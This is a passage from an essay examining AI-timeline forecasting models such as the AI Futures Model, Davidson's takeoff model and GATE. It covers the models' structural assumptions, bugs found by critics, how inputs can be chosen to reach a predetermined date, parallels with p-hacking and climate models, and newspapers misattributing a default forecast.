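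Whether those inputs *should* move together is a separate question. Kokotajlo has doubts about the result, because if AC arrives late, companies will have accumulated enormous computing power by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast. A playground that forced the sliders to move together would prevent some implausible combinations, but it would also impose its builders' opinion on questions like this one.

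Formal sensitivity analysis handles interactions between inputs better than correlations between them. Davidson's ranking changes one input at a time, so it can miss interactions, just as a visitor moving one slider can. Kwa's analysis of the simpler model in the METR note varied one input while drawing the others at random, which averages its effect over many settings of the rest. Variance-based methods also estimate how much of the spread in the results comes from inputs acting together. But the results still depend on how the analyst draws the inputs, and Kwa drew them independently. Kwa found that dates after 2036 require two inputs to be high at once. If each has a 10% chance of being that high, both will be high in 1% of independent draws, but in as many as 10% of draws if the same underlying fact drives both.

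Observations can also link inputs, even if nobody has thought about how they are related. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, they ruled out combinations of inputs, not particular values of any one input. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 made the predicted date of the superhuman AI researcher later, because most of the simulations that reached 1.7 by November had been accelerating more steeply than that. As with the two staff surveys, one measurement gives a level, like U, and you need a second measurement to learn anything about the growth rate, like D.

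## Assumptions that no slider reaches

Moving a slider, filtering simulations and doing a Monte Carlo run all change the numbers that go into the equations, but not the equations. A Monte Carlo run may use 10,000 sets of inputs and give dates spread over half a century, but every date depends on the same rules for how research turns into progress. If those rules are wrong, the whole spread may be in the wrong place, even though the chart will look just as reasonable.

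A standard formula from statistics shows what is missing. If T is the date of a milestone and M is the choice of model, then

Var(T) = average of Var(T | M) + variance of Average(T | M)

The first term is the spread of dates inside each model, averaged over the models a person takes seriously. The second is the spread between the models' average dates, which a playground with one set of equations leaves out. Suppose someone trusts two models equally, the models' average dates are five years apart, and each model has a standard deviation of three years. The combined standard deviation is 3.9 years, 30% more than that of either model alone.

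A gap of five years is realistic. The AI Futures Project produced one between two of its own models within eight months.

### A five-year revision

The older model, a program of about 300 lines, accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its milestone was the superhuman coder (SC), which is a higher bar than AC. An SC matches a company with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. With Lifland's median inputs and time horizon doublings that get easier, the older model put SC in January 2027. The AI Futures Model, also with Lifland's median inputs, put it in December 2031.

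The forecasters broke the five years down roughly like this:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New input values, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| AI speeds up research less before SC arrives | 2 years |
| Computing and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computation for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

Sliders on the older model could have reproduced the first year. The other four years came from changes to the equations and the projections fed into them.

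The two-year item has two causes. In the older model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software progress ran twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that this ignored diminishing returns. The AI Futures Model includes them by having software grow at the rate R × S^(−β). Suppose research effort R is growing steadily and AI then doubles it permanently. Software progress doubles at first, but this uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth gradually returns to its old rate. Software ends up ahead of where it would have been by a factor of 2^(1/β), or about 2.4 if β is 0.8. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, that lead equals less than ten months of normal progress, whereas the same doubling in the older model added an extra year of progress every year.

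The other cause is how AI's effect on research speed grows on the way to SC. In Lifland's median inputs, AI multiplies research speed by 1.1 in 2025 and by 8.5 at SC. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these two numbers, about 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the part above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, and this would have given a multiplier of about 1.9. The bug accounted for roughly half of the difference between the two models on this point, and the older model's more optimistic method of interpolating accounted for the rest.

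Correcting these mistakes was right, but the corrected date now looks less accurate than the original. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they calculate that AI's present effect on the pace of progress is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Perhaps the old errors compensated for something that both models leave out. Either way, removing every known mistake from a model can make its forecast less accurate.

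### Two curves through eleven points

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of the older model. titotal disagreed with some of the inputs, but objected mainly to the equations, which seemed barely justified or tested.

titotal gave the clearest demonstration by fitting two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's time horizon measurements, which then covered eleven AI systems. The first curve has the form the forecasters used, in which each doubling takes about 8% less time than the last. In the second, the growth rate rises gradually. The curves fit the data almost equally well, but when extended to 2030, the first reaches an infinite time horizon and the second reaches a few months.

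A slider for how much easier doublings get can't turn the first curve into the second. Using other curves, each with a plausible argument for which data points to trust, titotal got dates for superhuman coding that ranged from 2026 to never, the latter from an S-curve that levels off. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* agrees with this part entirely.

They also kept the curve, although it doesn't match Lifland's own beliefs. Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings are at different task lengths, without looking at what the estimates implied for the forecast. His estimates suggested that doublings get noticeably easier only once tasks take weeks or months, whereas in the model they get easier from the start. The forecasters tried other curves, found none that was both better and about as simple, and used the old one again in the AI Futures Model. Its slider applies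 the same percentage to every doubling, so a visitor who agrees with Lifland can't make the effect start later.

In another test, titotal ran the older model backwards. It had AI multiplying the speed of research by about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. This exposed the interpolation bug. A user could have hidden the problem by changing an input, but only by setting the speed-up at SC to 1.17, which would mean that an AI able to replace every programmer would barely speed up research.

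Fixing the bug delayed the predicted arrival of SC by nine months. Another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted further corrections, and the forecasters made a few of their own. Together, these changes moved the median of the simulations from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

titotal also found a sensitivity test that could hardly have failed. The project's second forecasting method began with the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-curve to past scores, assumed a ceiling of 2.0, and reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But all of those ceilings are above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. titotal then read the code and found that the simulations didn't use the fitted curve at all, because the forecasters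 had entered their own dates.

The date at which the time horizon becomes infinite depends on how long the first doubling takes and how quickly later doublings get shorter, but not on where the time horizon starts. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for SC was still 2026. The forecasters reply that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on the length of the tasks, not on the date. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the first would have to take 16 years instead of four and a half months. That makes sense, but the code didn't contain this rule, so the user had no way of knowing about it.

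### Is a least-bad model good enough?

titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it. Lifland accepts that many inputs are intuitive estimates and thinks this is unavoidable for now. As Lifland told AXRP, it will remain so until forecasters find a trend that most of them would extrapolate in the same way, and roughly agree on what level of it amounts to an automated coder.

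Lifland's main defence is that people have to decide anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on when AGI will arrive, because the degree pays off over decades. If they refuse to estimate a date and ignore the subject, they in effect assume that AGI is far away. The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. Publishing a model also lets critics see its builders' reasoning and find mistakes, as titotal did.

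This is a good reason to build the model and consult it, but not to trust the width of its distribution. The best available model can still be far too confident, and being better than a few other attempts is little evidence of how wrong it is likely to be.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

If structure matters this much, one way to check a complicated model is to build a simpler one and see whether the answer changes. Kwa did this in February 2026 for METR. The model has three equations:

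R = [L ÷ (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v × [ln(C × S) − ln E₅₀]))

R is research output, L is human labour, C is computation, S is software efficiency and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Dividing L by 1 − f represents people moving to the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computation, and β again sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how steeply f rises around that point.

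Kwa left out or simplified several parts of the AI Futures Model:

- Research taste, which needs about six parameters in the larger model, is gone.
- So is the time horizon. Kwa assumes directly that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026.
- AI's share of the work approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the larger model, the curve for coding would level off at 105%, so AI takes over the last coding task at some definite point.
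- More work on one task can't make up at all for less on another. The larger model allows a little substitution.
- Unlimited computation would give unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which the larger model rules out. Kwa notes that this change makes dates earlier.

The note's summary gives late 2032 as the median date for AI to do 99% of AI research, but its list of observations gives mid-2032. Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's findings are "fairly robust to simplifications", and that any reasonable model will put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

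The date is easy to approximate by hand. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI does 37.5% of the work in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85. For AI's share to rise from 37.5% to 99%, ln[f ÷ (1 − f)] has to rise by 5.1, which requires the logarithm of effective compute to rise by 5.1 × 2.85, or about 14.6. Software is improving fivefold a year and computation is growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and its logarithm rises by about 2.6. At that rate, AI reaches 99% in a little under six years, in late 2031. Computation grows more slowly after 2029, which helps explain why the simulations give a later date.

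### What the agreement is worth

Kwa's result is useful to readers who find research taste too vague or distrust the time horizon trend, because the date still falls in the early 2030s without either.

Kwa's model is based on the AI Futures Model. It keeps the same rule for software progress and approximates the same projections of computing. Kwa took the input ranges from other timelines models and from "asking around". The computing projections matter a great deal because, with mid-range values, growth in computation alone raises research output more than a hundredfold by 2035, while 99% automation raises it less than threefold. If computing grows much more slowly than both models assume, their forecasts will be too early.

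They also share an S-shaped curve for automation, and none of the eight parameters changes that shape. In GATE, AI's share of tasks instead rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. If a straight line starts at 37.5% with the same slope that Kwa's curve has there, it reaches 99% in about three years, at the end of 2028. The two shapes would be hard to tell apart using present-day data on automation.

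Readers of the forum version of the METR note noticed this too. One added bottlenecks to the model, expecting a large effect, but the date moved by only about two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing mattered much more. Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas for measuring it.

Another commenter, a developer of the AI Futures Model, thought the simple model was "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa replied that the model's spread was narrower than Kwa's own overall uncertainty, but didn't want to widen the inputs artificially to make up for what the model omits. That is a fair way to build a model, but someone who takes the spread on the chart as the full uncertainty will be more confident than Kwa is.

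Both models do badly when checked against the events of November 2026. In Kwa's model, with the same mid-range values, AI has to do about 92% of the work to multiply research output by 1.7, which happens in 2029. If METR's later estimate of Anthropic's progress is right, AI had that effect by November 2026. Hardly any of the larger model's simulations had reached that multiplier by then. So the two models agreed partly because both predicted progress that was too slow.

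### What the forecasters add by hand

The people who build these models know that the equations leave things out, so they adjust the results. These were some of the adjustments when the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025:

| Forecaster and forecast | Model's output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, median for AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, 90th percentile for AC | 2062 | 2085 |
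| Lifland, chance of less than one year from AC to superintelligence | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland, chance of less than three years | 43% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo, median for AC | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, median for superhuman AI researcher | 2030 | 2031 |

Lifland worries about data because the model has no separate input for it and in effect assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland's faster takeoff allows for automated chipmaking, the wider economy, and the possibility that companies will switch to kinds of research that need more labour and less computation once AI labour is plentiful.

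Kokotajlo had private information that pointed to earlier dates, but he moved the model's dates a year later, mainly out of caution. He also widened the distribution at both ends, with a 9% chance of AC by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. A visitor can't check private information or enter it into a playground.

He was also torn between the model and his own sense that events would unfold much as in *AI 2027*, but a year or two later. He thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. Eleven months later, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so his intuition seems to have been closer here.

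Hand adjustments can make up a large part of a forecast, especially at the late end. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these all-things-considered forecasts for AC, all of which assume that nobody slows development down:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
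| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts use the same equations, but their 10th percentiles are five months apart and their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Some of this gap comes from different inputs and weights, and some from adjustments made after the model had run.

### Partial remedies

The checkboxes on aifuturesmodel.com and GATE's add-ons make some structural assumptions adjustable, so users can test whether a conclusion depends on a particular feature. But a checkbox can only remove a feature the builders included. Neither page has a switch for a shortage of training data, because neither model represents one.

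Menus are a little more flexible than sliders because they let visitors replace one method with another, but the anchoring dropdown on aifuturesmodel.com changes only how the model estimates the date of AC. A menu for the shape of the automation curve would probably be more useful than several of the existing sliders, because the date differs so much between an S-curve and a straight line.

Open code lets people who can program examine and change any assumption in a model. titotal's backward run and the RE-Bench discovery both depended on it, as did the finding that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* time horizon forecast didn't come from the model. Lifland checked the graph against real simulations and agreed that it wasn't representative. Visitors who never read the code also benefit from corrections, particularly if the builders pay for them, as the AI Futures Project did when it gave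 titotal and Johnson $500 each.

Running a model backwards takes little compute, and a playground could show the result on the same chart as the forecast. But Kwa thinks it isn't feasible to test the simple model properly against the past, because AI did so little research before 2025 that there is hardly anything to compare. The AI Futures Model partly avoids this problem by starting its simulation more than a decade ago and using that history to help set β, which controls how quickly ideas get harder to find. That history still can't show what happens when AI does most of the research.

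Comparing rival models is the only one of these remedies that estimates the missing term in the variance formula. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that GATE's median inputs gave AGI in 2034, a few years later than Davidson's model with updated inputs. No playground shows rival models' results next to its own, and visitors to one that did would need to know how the models are related. Lifland told AXRP that the AI Futures Model treats the returns to research in a similar way to Davidson's model, and both GATE and Davidson's model take their training requirement from Cotra.

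For the crudest and most independent of the rivals, the forecasters took the yearly revenue of the leading AI companies, about $20 billion and growing roughly fourfold a year, and extended it until it reached $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy. That happens at the end of 2031. The calculation assumes only that revenue keeps growing at the same rate for six years, and nothing about research, chips or automation. The forecasters themselves considered this a bit silly.

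## Choosing inputs to reach an answer fixed in advance

When takeoffspeeds.com opened in 2023, Kokotajlo urged people to spend ten minutes with it and suggested two exercises. One was to go through the five or ten most important inputs, set each to the value they thought was right, and see what each change did. The other was to try to make the model match what they already felt about timelines and takeoff, and see how hard that was.

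Unlike the first exercise, where the date follows from the inputs, the second starts with a date and works back to inputs that produce it. This deliberate back-fitting is harmless as long as nobody treats the date as a finding.

Kokotajlo's own attempt had something of both. He loaded the "best guess" preset and made three changes:

| Input | Davidson's best guess | Kokotajlo's value |
|---|---|---|
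| Training requirement for AGI | 10^36 FLOP | 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| FLOP gap | 10^4 | 10^2 |

In the resulting run, AI could do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and a "singularity", or runaway progress, followed in mid-2028. Almost two years before this run, Kokotajlo had written a story about how the next five years might go, and while writing it he had expected the singularity around mid-2028. He found the match close enough to tentatively adopt the run as part of the story.

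### Did the settings have reasons of their own?

The match is only worth something if Kokotajlo would have picked the same values without knowing which date he wanted.

Kokotajlo already had the training requirement of 3 × 10^29 in 2021, before the playground existed, so he can't have chosen it to suit the playground. But he also had it in mind when he wrote the story, so both of the dates he compared depend on the same number. Their agreement suggests that Davidson's model gives roughly the date Kokotajlo had reached without it. It isn't evidence that the training requirement is right, and 3 × 10^29 is about 30 times lower than even the median in Davidson's "aggressive" run.

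The higher software returns had the best independent support. Kokotajlo favoured 2.5 regardless of the training requirement, because it fitted the measurements better. Davidson chose 1.25 to be cautious, and estimated that a bolder assumption about past progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Later work hasn't settled which value is right. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the returns between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for shortages of computation and for AI becoming smarter.

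The narrower FLOP gap follows from Davidson's own reasoning. Davidson thought that a system trained with 10^27 effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest run of the time, still couldn't readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. If AGI needs 3 × 10^29, the gap must be smaller than a factor of 300. Narrowing the gap alone delays AGI. That wouldn't help someone who wanted the earliest possible date, but it can help someone matching a particular date, as Kokotajlo was.

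All three values therefore had some justification, but the target was weaker. Kokotajlo had published the story only as far as 2026. When introducing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, he wrote that he had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out". Readers in 2023 had only his recollection that he had expected a singularity around 2028, and he hadn't said beforehand how close a date would count as a match. He also marked two of the three changes as optional, which allows four combinations, but reported the result of only one. He did list the settings, so anyone could run the other three.

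His date now looks much more plausible than the preset's, which was in the 2040s. But he expected that date before the playground existed, and the run added little support for it.

### Reaching January 2035 with three inputs

The three-input uplift model shows how back-fitting works in practice. Suppose a visitor feels sure that AC will arrive in January 2035, about 101 months after August 2026. With D for the doubling time of uplift minus one, U for the uplift now and A for the uplift at AC, the visitor needs

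D × log₂[(A − 1) ÷ (U − 1)] = 101

Kokotajlo's medians give 21. Changing one input at a time, the visitor would need these values:

| Input changed alone | Kokotajlo's median | Value that gives January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, D | 5 months | 24 months |
| Uplift at AC, A | 20 | 1.2 million |
| Uplift now, U | 2 | 1.000016 |

An uplift of 1.000016 means that AI saves a programmer about half a second in an eight-hour day. The doubling time of 24 months is less absurd, but it is nearly seven times the 3.5 months that the forecasters derive from Anthropic's surveys, so anyone who saw it would ask for an explanation.

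The visitor can avoid that question by changing all three inputs:

| Uplift now | Uplift at AC | Doublings needed | Doubling time that gives January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4.2 | 24 months |
| 2 | 32 | 5.0 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 32 | 7.3 | 14 months |
| 1.04 | 32 | 9.6 | 10.5 months |

The settings in the last row look fairly reasonable. The 1.04 is from METR's study of programmers, the 32 is the median result of the full AI Futures Model, and the 10.5 months is only about twice Kokotajlo's median. The visitor needs a wait 4.8 times as long, and gets it by multiplying the number of doublings by 2.3 and the length of each by 2.1.

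But these values are less moderate than they look, because the visitor has taken the slow end every time. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest that present uplift could be, METR thought its own estimates were too low, and the forecasters suspect that 32 is too high.

The more inputs a model has, the less someone needs to change each one to reach a chosen answer. Suppose that a forecast is the sum of k independent inputs that matter equally, and that someone moves each input z standard deviations towards a later date. The forecast moves by k × z input standard deviations. Its own standard deviation is only √k times that of a single input, so it ends up z × √k of its own standard deviations from its median. With 33 inputs, moving each by half a standard deviation moves the forecast by 2.9. Each change is easy to defend, since almost a third of random draws would lie further out on the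 same side, but random draws would produce a forecast that late only about once in 500 tries. The inputs of the AI Futures Model are correlated and matter unequally, so the exact figure doesn't apply to it. Still, someone can defend every input separately and end up with a very unlikely forecast.

Back-fitting works just as well for early dates. A visitor can get AC in January 2027 by setting U to 4, the average answer in Anthropic's April survey, and D to two months, based on the uncorrected growth between the two surveys. Two people can cite a source for nearly every number they enter and still get dates eight years apart.

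### "Almost any result one desires"

Well before the AI playgrounds existed, the economist Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that climate modellers have so much freedom in choosing equations and inputs that they can get "almost any result one desires". Pindyck was criticising integrated assessment models, the family that includes DICE and that Epoch AI followed in building GATE. Some choices may seem more reasonable than others, but Pindyck thinks each modeller decides what counts as reasonable.

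The main example is the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015), Nordhaus's estimate is $11 and the British economist Nicholas Stern's work implies more than $200. They used different models, but most of the gap comes from the discount rate, which determines how much future losses count today. In the simplest case it is

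R = δ + η × g

where δ is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing, η, as in GATE, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and g is the growth of consumption per person. With g at 2%, Nordhaus's choices give 5.5% and Stern's about 2%. A loss of $100 a century from now is then worth about 50 cents today to Nordhaus and $14 to Stern. Pindyck points out that if the two had swapped all their inputs, Nordhaus would have got the high number and Stern the low one.

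GATE has sliders for similar quantities, but the discount rate affects its results less because the benefits of automation arrive much sooner than those of preventing climate change. Lowering the rate from 7% to 3% makes wellbeing ten years ahead count 1.5 times as much, and wellbeing a century ahead 55 times as much. Someone who wanted a particular answer from GATE would do better to change the training requirement, whose range covers eight orders of magnitude.

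A modeller who draws the inputs at random is still free to choose their distributions. Pindyck compared three plausible distributions for future warming that had the same mean and variance, and they implied very different amounts that society should be willing to pay to avoid the warming.

Defenders of the climate models reply that experts have some model in their heads anyway, so it is better to write it down. Pindyck accepts that economists learned a good deal from the early models about how emissions, temperature and output affect one another. He objects to using such models for numerical policy advice, where a complicated program makes an opinion look scientific. He compares this to the "Limits to Growth" models of the early 1970s, which attached growth rates to a few simple claims about running out of resources. People trusted those models partly because running them required a computer.

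Pindyck would rather ask experts how likely a few possible disasters are. For example, they might give a 20% chance of losing 10% of world output, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50%. Economists would then divide the value of avoiding these losses by the emission cuts needed to avoid them, and repeat the calculation with several discount rates.

The uplift formula is about as simple as Pindyck could want, but the visitor still used it to reach January 2035. Its simplicity makes it easier for others to see what the visitor did. A reader can spot a present uplift of 1.04 in a list of three inputs and object within a minute. If the visitor had spread the same bias over 33 inputs, finding it could take days.

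Another reason Pindyck's argument applies less fully to AI forecasts is that researchers can measure coding uplift, if badly, whereas no measurement will settle how much people ought to care about their great-grandchildren. New measurements of uplift leave less room for back-fitting, and even informal estimates help. Greenblatt's private estimate is that AI makes AI research staff 1.7 times as productive, and the forecasters presume the figure for coding alone is higher. A visitor who accepted an uplift of at least 1.7 today would need a doubling time of at least 18 months to reach January 2035, even with an uplift of 32 at AC.

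### Eighteen hundred ways to study the economy

Back-fitting is closely related to what statisticians call *p-hacking*, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a publishable result. The usual threshold is a p-value below 0.05, which means that if there were no real effect, data at least this striking would turn up less than 5% of the time. That 5% rate applies to a single analysis chosen beforehand. A researcher who runs 14 independent analyses when there is no real effect has a 51% chance that at least one will pass.

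In 2015, the news site FiveThirtyEight published an interactive page that let readers try this themselves on the question of whether the US economy does better under Democrats or Republicans. The page accompanied an article by Christie Aschwanden and had graphics by Ritchie King. *538 on p-hacking* (2015) explains that readers chose among several measures of the economy and several ways of quantifying each party's power, and the page showed whether the result was statistically significant. According to The Daily Dot, 1,078 of the 1,800 possible combinations (60%) gave a publishable result. FlowingData's *Lessons in statistical significance, uncertainty, and their role in science* adds that readers could easily "prove" that either party was good for the economy.

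A forecasting playground allows far more combinations. Using only a low, a middle and a high value for each of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters gives more than five quadrillion, and the five main sliders alone give 243. Playgrounds also have no equivalent of the 5% threshold, the known standard that p-hacking violates. A date from a playground looks the same whether it came from the visitor's first attempt or the fiftieth.

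Yet the FiveThirtyEight page also shows the value of interactive tools, because readers learned how p-hacking works by doing it. A forecasting page could teach back-fitting in the same way, by letting readers enter a date first and then displaying the least extreme set of inputs that produces it.

### What one would have to believe

Besides serving as a warning, such a page would let visitors work backward from a forecast to the assumptions it requires. A visitor who expects AC in January 2035 could learn that, if uplift is 2 today, it has to grow about five times more slowly than Kokotajlo thinks. If that seems hard to believe, the visitor has a reason to reconsider the date.

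Different routes to the same date also make different predictions about the near future:

| D | U | A | AC arrives | Uplift in August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2 | 20 | May 2028 | 6.3 |
| 24 months | 2 | 20 | January 2035 | 2.4 |
| 10.5 months | 1.04 | 32 | January 2035 | 1.09 |

Even a rough study should be able to distinguish an uplift of 1.09 from one of 2.4. So a visitor who chose inputs to reach a fixed date can still test those inputs long before 2035.

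Davidson also worked backward in this way. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* argues that slow takeoff requires AGI to be very hard to build, because it is hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years from the model unless the training requirement is 10^38 FLOP or more. One critic of the model objected that this follows only if the model can represent the other ways takeoff might be slow. For example, AI might automate the easy tasks quickly and then run short of good training data for the rest. Investors might then lose interest, and takeoff could be slow even though AGI needed only a modest amount of computation. Davidson's model has no input for data, so experimenting with it would not reveal this possibility. Working backward therefore shows what someone would have to believe, assuming the model's equations are right.

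The same critic used back-fitting to attack another of Davidson's conclusions, that for a given training requirement, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. Three changes together reverse this conclusion: a FLOP gap of 10^7, a ρ of −1.25 for research instead of −0.5, and no option to make up for less training with longer thinking. Practical obstacles to automating the harder tasks could plausibly cause all three. Choosing values for their result is legitimate here because a single coherent counterexample, even an improbable one, refutes a claim about what always happens. It wouldn't show that a slower takeoff probably means later AGI.

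Fitting a model to a measurement is different from fitting it to a date for AC, which nobody has observed. The AI Futures Project sets the capability needed for AC so that the model matches the present growth of uplift, which people have at least tried to observe. Someone may still have good reasons from outside the model to expect AC in 2035, and can use the model to work out what those reasons imply about uplift. But they can't then cite the model as further support for 2035, because that would count the same reasons twice.

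### Setting inputs without looking at the date

Like visitors, the people who build forecasting models face the temptation to choose inputs that give the answer they want. The AI Futures Project's forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs in August 2026, except that Lifland looked at the simplified uplift model. They admit that they may still have been biased.

That exception matters because uplift is the anchor the forecasters weight most, and because Lifland's opinion also influenced Kokotajlo's inputs. The survey evidence led Kokotajlo to a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he chose five, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both sensed that the true figure was longer. That choice delays AC by six months. Lifland may well have held his opinion before seeing any results, but nobody outside the project can check.

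Not looking at the results also only partly protects experts. Someone who has worked on a model for a year knows which way each input moves the date and roughly how far, and remembers their last forecast.

The agreement between Kokotajlo's three AC dates may carry less weight because he could have guessed a revenue and an uplift to fit the world he expected in 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues had reported his median as mid-2028 a few months earlier. But the combined result came out around December 2027, about half a year before that median, which is some evidence that he didn't simply reproduce the old date.

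Suppose each method's date has two errors, one shared by all three methods and one of its own, each with a standard deviation of two years. A single method's date then has a standard deviation of 2.8 years. Averaging the three dates reduces this to 2.3 years, whereas averaging dates from three fully independent methods of the same quality would reduce it to 1.6. Agreement among the three dates suggests that the methods' own errors are small, but the shared error could still be any size. Kokotajlo became only slightly more confident, which seems about right.

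He was less critical of a fourth comparison. If progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, AC would come in mid-2027, and at 60% it would come in early 2028. Kokotajlo remarked on how well this fitted the other methods. But the forecasters had measured the pace at 70 to 90%, so the 60% figure, which fitted better, was outside their range.

Bias can also affect which inputs people question. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* offers five arguments about Davidson's model, all for later dates. They may all be right, but a reader can't tell whether an equally careful search would have found as many arguments for earlier dates.

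One of them is that researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts more than Davidson assumed. The model represents this with an exponent. Doubling the research effort raises a year's progress by 62% when the exponent is 0.7, but by only 7% when it is 0.1. The review found that lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 with the "best guess" preset. A commenter replied that the same change adds only two years with the aggressive settings and three with the commenter's own. The commenter also thought that the inefficiency caused by AI hype shouldn't matter much, and that if it changed the results wildly, that would be a reason to doubt the model.

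Someone may reject a model's result because a small change to an input moved it too much. This can be a sensible check if they said beforehand how large an effect would be reasonable, since a model that overreacts to a small change probably has something wrong with it. Otherwise, it can be a way to dismiss any result they dislike.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to write down, before running the model, the inputs, the expected date, and how close a result must be to count as agreement. If Kokotajlo had published the end of his story in 2021, the match in 2023 would have been more impressive. A group can go further by having different people set the inputs for each method without seeing one another's numbers. That would have made the agreement between the three anchors much more informative.

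Each input also needs a reason that would make sense to someone who didn't know how it affects the date. Kokotajlo's case for higher software returns meets this standard, because it concerns how fast algorithms have improved. He also lowered the time horizon required for AC because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That reason meets the standard less well, because an overall impression of how close AI is to replacing programmers is already almost a forecast of AC. Inputs left at their defaults need reasons too. Takeoffspeeds.com shows Davidson's justification for each value, so visitors can at least decide whether they accept it.

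Publishing the full settings lets other people repeat the run and check whether the settings consistently favor one direction. Reporting how many settings one tried also helps, because readers can't reconstruct that part of p-hacking afterwards.

Finally, forecasters can report the range of results that their reasons allow, instead of the result from one favoured combination of inputs. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson did this for the most disputed input, the training requirement. With a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP, Davidson gave a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and a 50% chance of one shorter than three years. With a median of 10^31 FLOP, those chances would be 40% and 70%. Readers who thought 10^36 FLOP was far too high could see how much a lower requirement would change the forecast.

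The visitor with the 2035 date could do the same. Suppose the visitor considers doubling times from 3.5 to 10 months, a present uplift from 1.2 to 4, and an uplift at AC from 20 to 32. The dates then run from May 2027 to September 2032. To get January 2035, the visitor would have to go outside at least one of these ranges and explain why.

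## How defaults and interaction affect what readers conclude

A visitor who wants a playground to forecast AC in 2035 at least has to move some sliders and find reasons for the new values. Visitors can also read a date off a playground without changing any settings. Several newspapers did this with aifuturesmodel.com in January 2026 and attributed the date to the wrong person.

### A date that neither forecaster held

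When the AI Futures Project launched the page at the end of December 2025, the default chart used Lifland's median inputs, and a note at the top left said so. But Kokotajlo is the project's best-known member, and the newspapers wrote about him.

The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* also gave 2034. It quoted "around 2030" from a post by Kokotajlo on X as well, without commenting on the difference. It presented the post as his explanation of the new model, although he had written it in November, before the model came out. By 7 January the story had reached the trade press, with TechCentral.ie's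 *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026).

The AI Futures Project published a correction on 27 January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead. They wrote that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had all implied that the default forecast was Kokotajlo's. The project changed the default to his inputs sometime between the articles and the correction.

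The default date of 2034 for superintelligence was later than Kokotajlo's forecast and earlier than Lifland's. Lifland's own median for AGI, after adjustments, was January 2035, and superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. The default curve showed what happens when every input has its median value, which can differ noticeably from the median of many simulations.

The newspapers also compared it with a different kind of number. The 2027 in *AI 2027* was the single most likely year, or mode. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median comes after the mode, because all the less likely later years together carry a lot of probability. Comparing medians with medians gives much smaller shifts:

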